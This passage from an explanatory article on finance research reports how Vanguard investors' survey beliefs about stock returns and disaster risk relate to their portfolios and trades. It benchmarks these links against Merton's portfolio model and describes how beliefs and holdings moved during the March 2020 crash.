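To judge whether 1.18 is small, Giglio and colleagues compared it with the prediction of a standard portfolio model by the economist Robert Merton:

share in stocks = (expected return − safe return) / (γ × variance of returns).

Here γ is the investor's risk aversion, which is usually between 3 and 10 in experiments. Stock returns have a standard deviation of about 20% a year, so their variance is about 0.04. An extra percentage point of expected return should therefore raise the share in stocks by 0.01/(γ × 0.04). The table also shows the model's optimal share in stocks when they are expected to return six points more than a safe asset.

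| Risk aversion (γ) | Extra share in stocks per point of expected return | Recommended share in stocks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.25 points | 37.5% |
| 6 | 4.2 points | 25% |
| 10 | 2.5 points | 15% |
| 21 | 1.2 points | 7% |
| 36 | 0.7 points | 4% |

A risk aversion of about 21 would explain the corrected slope, but investors that cautious would own almost no stocks, and the average respondent has 67.5% of her Vanguard portfolio in them. For shared errors to make a true slope of 4.2 appear as 1.18, their variance would need to be about two and a half times the variance of the beliefs.

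The model assumes that investors always pay attention, trade freely and trust their own beliefs. Slopes are higher among investors who come closer to doing so.

| Group | Corrected slope |
|---|---|
| Trade less than 0.5% of their portfolio a month | 0.74 |
| Trade more than 4% a month | 1.76 |
| Log in less than once a month | 1.05 |
| Log in on seven or more days a month | 1.64 |
| Not confident in their stock answers | 0.81 |
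| Extremely confident | 1.45 |

Taxes matter too. Among people with both ordinary and tax-advantaged accounts, the slope was 1.20 in the ordinary accounts and 1.42 in the tax-advantaged ones, where selling doesn't trigger a tax bill. For investors who trade heavily, log in often and are extremely confident, the slope in tax-advantaged accounts was 3.55. Giglio and colleagues treat this as powerful evidence that such obstacles explain the gap. But the standard error is 1.33, so the true slope could plausibly be from about 1 to 6.

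Choukhmane and Earnest suggest another reason for weak reactions: investors who are optimistic about stocks are often optimistic about other assets too, so they have less reason to move money into stocks. In their survey, people who expected high stock returns also tended to expect high returns on Treasury bills and rising house prices. In their simulations, allowing for these links cut the response of stock holdings to expected stock returns by 21%. The effect is probably smaller for Vanguard clients, because taking their bond forecasts into account barely changed the slope.

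### When beliefs turn into trades

Most of the link between beliefs and portfolios comes from lasting differences between people. Giglio and colleagues split each forecast into the person's average across waves and the deviation from that average in a given wave. People whose average was one point higher held 1.39 points more in stocks, but a one-point increase in the deviation went with only 0.18 points more. Noise explains part of the difference, since it tends to cancel out in a person's average. Slow trading explains more, because a new belief can't affect a portfolio until the investor trades.

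Respondents' average answers also predicted what they had owned in January 2011, six years before the survey began, with a slope of 0.72. This makes it less likely that stable answers are just habits, but it raises the possibility that holdings shape beliefs. Respondents whose stocks had done better since 2011 were more optimistic about the market.

Trading records, which show the order of events more clearly, suggest that beliefs affect whether investors buy or sell stocks but have little to do with when they trade. Giglio and colleagues looked at 22,439 intervals between one person's consecutive answers and counted a trade if it changed the share in stocks by at least one percentage point. A larger change in someone's forecast didn't make a trade noticeably more likely. But when people did trade, each extra percentage point of expected return at the start of the interval made them 1.5 percentage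 points more likely to increase their share in stocks. Each point by which the forecast rose during the interval added another percentage point to that likelihood.

### What the bins add

In Merton's formula, the share an investor should hold in stocks also depends on her uncertainty, which only the bins measure. If an investor with a risk aversion of 4 expects a six-point premium, raising her standard deviation from 20% to 30% should cut her share in stocks from 37.5% to 16.7%. Among Vanguard respondents with the same expected return, a standard deviation ten points higher was associated with a stock share only 1.35 points lower.

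Even this small link mostly disappeared when Giglio and colleagues added the disaster probability to the comparison. The coefficient on the standard deviation shrank from −0.135 to −0.036, which is indistinguishable from zero. The coefficient on the disaster probability was −0.116 and clearly different from zero. If Ben and Anna gave the same forecast and had the same implied standard deviation, Ben's 15% disaster probability would predict a stock share only about 1.7 percentage points lower than Anna's. The survey asks for this probability only once per wave, so researchers can't correct it for noise as they did the expected return. The true link between disaster probability and stock share is probably stronger, but it would still be small if it were twice as large as estimated.

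One explanation for the result is that investors care about large losses rather than spread, since the standard deviation also counts the chance of large gains. Noise could produce a similar pattern, because when two related measures enter the same regression, the more accurate one picks up part of the other's effect. Respondents state the disaster probability directly, while the standard deviation depends on assumptions about how probability is distributed within each bin. So the result doesn't prove that investors ignore spread. It does fit the idea that much of the stable variation in standard deviations comes from answering habits, because the part unrelated to the disaster probability has almost no relationship with people's portfolios.

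### The crash of March 2020

Bin answers changed during the 2020 stock market crash, which suggests they are not mostly habit. The average disaster probability rose by 3.5 percentage points between the February and March waves, while the random error in each average was about 0.2 points. The increase was largest at the top, where the 90th percentile rose from 10% to 20%. Disagreement, measured by the standard deviation of one-year forecasts across people, rose from 5.3 to 10.1 points. It was still about as high in mid-April, after the market had risen 25% from its low.

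Changes in people's answers were also correlated across questions. Those who raised their disaster probability for stocks tended to lower their return forecasts (a correlation of −0.36) and to raise their disaster probability for GDP (0.23). Unrelated errors wouldn't produce these correlations.

Of the 1,862 people who answered in March, 484 had also answered in February. Giglio and colleagues grouped these 484 people by their February answers, and the table shows totals from the researchers' figures for changes in the disaster probability.

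| Disaster probability in February | Fell | Unchanged or rose by less than 5 points | Rose by 5 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2.5% | 5% | 65% | 30% |
| 2.5% to 5% | 50% | 21% | 29% |
| 5% to 10% | 25% | 43% | 32% |
| 10% or more | 54% | 18% | 27% |

More than half of those who had been most worried became less worried. Giglio and colleagues suggest that some pessimists had expected a crash and, once it came, thought that prices had fallen far enough. Noise would produce the same pattern, because someone who typed 20% in February may have overstated her fear and would probably have given a lower number in March even without a crash. The same table for two quiet months would show how much of the movement is noise.

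Investors' trades were small by comparison. Giglio and colleagues divided the February respondents into thirds by their return forecasts. The most optimistic third began with 73% of their portfolios in stocks and sold enough to lower this by 1.05 percentage points by the end of March, measured at January prices. The most pessimistic third began with 62% and lowered it by 0.63 points. About 70% of respondents changed their portfolios by less than one percentage point.

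Between February and March, the average expected return on stocks fell by about five percentage points and the yield on one-year Treasury bills fell by one, so the expected advantage of stocks over bills shrank by about four. Under Merton's model, investors with a risk aversion between 4 and 6 should have cut their share in stocks by 17 to 25 points. Part of that cut happened without any trading, since a 19% drop in the market lowers a 70% share in stocks to about 65%.
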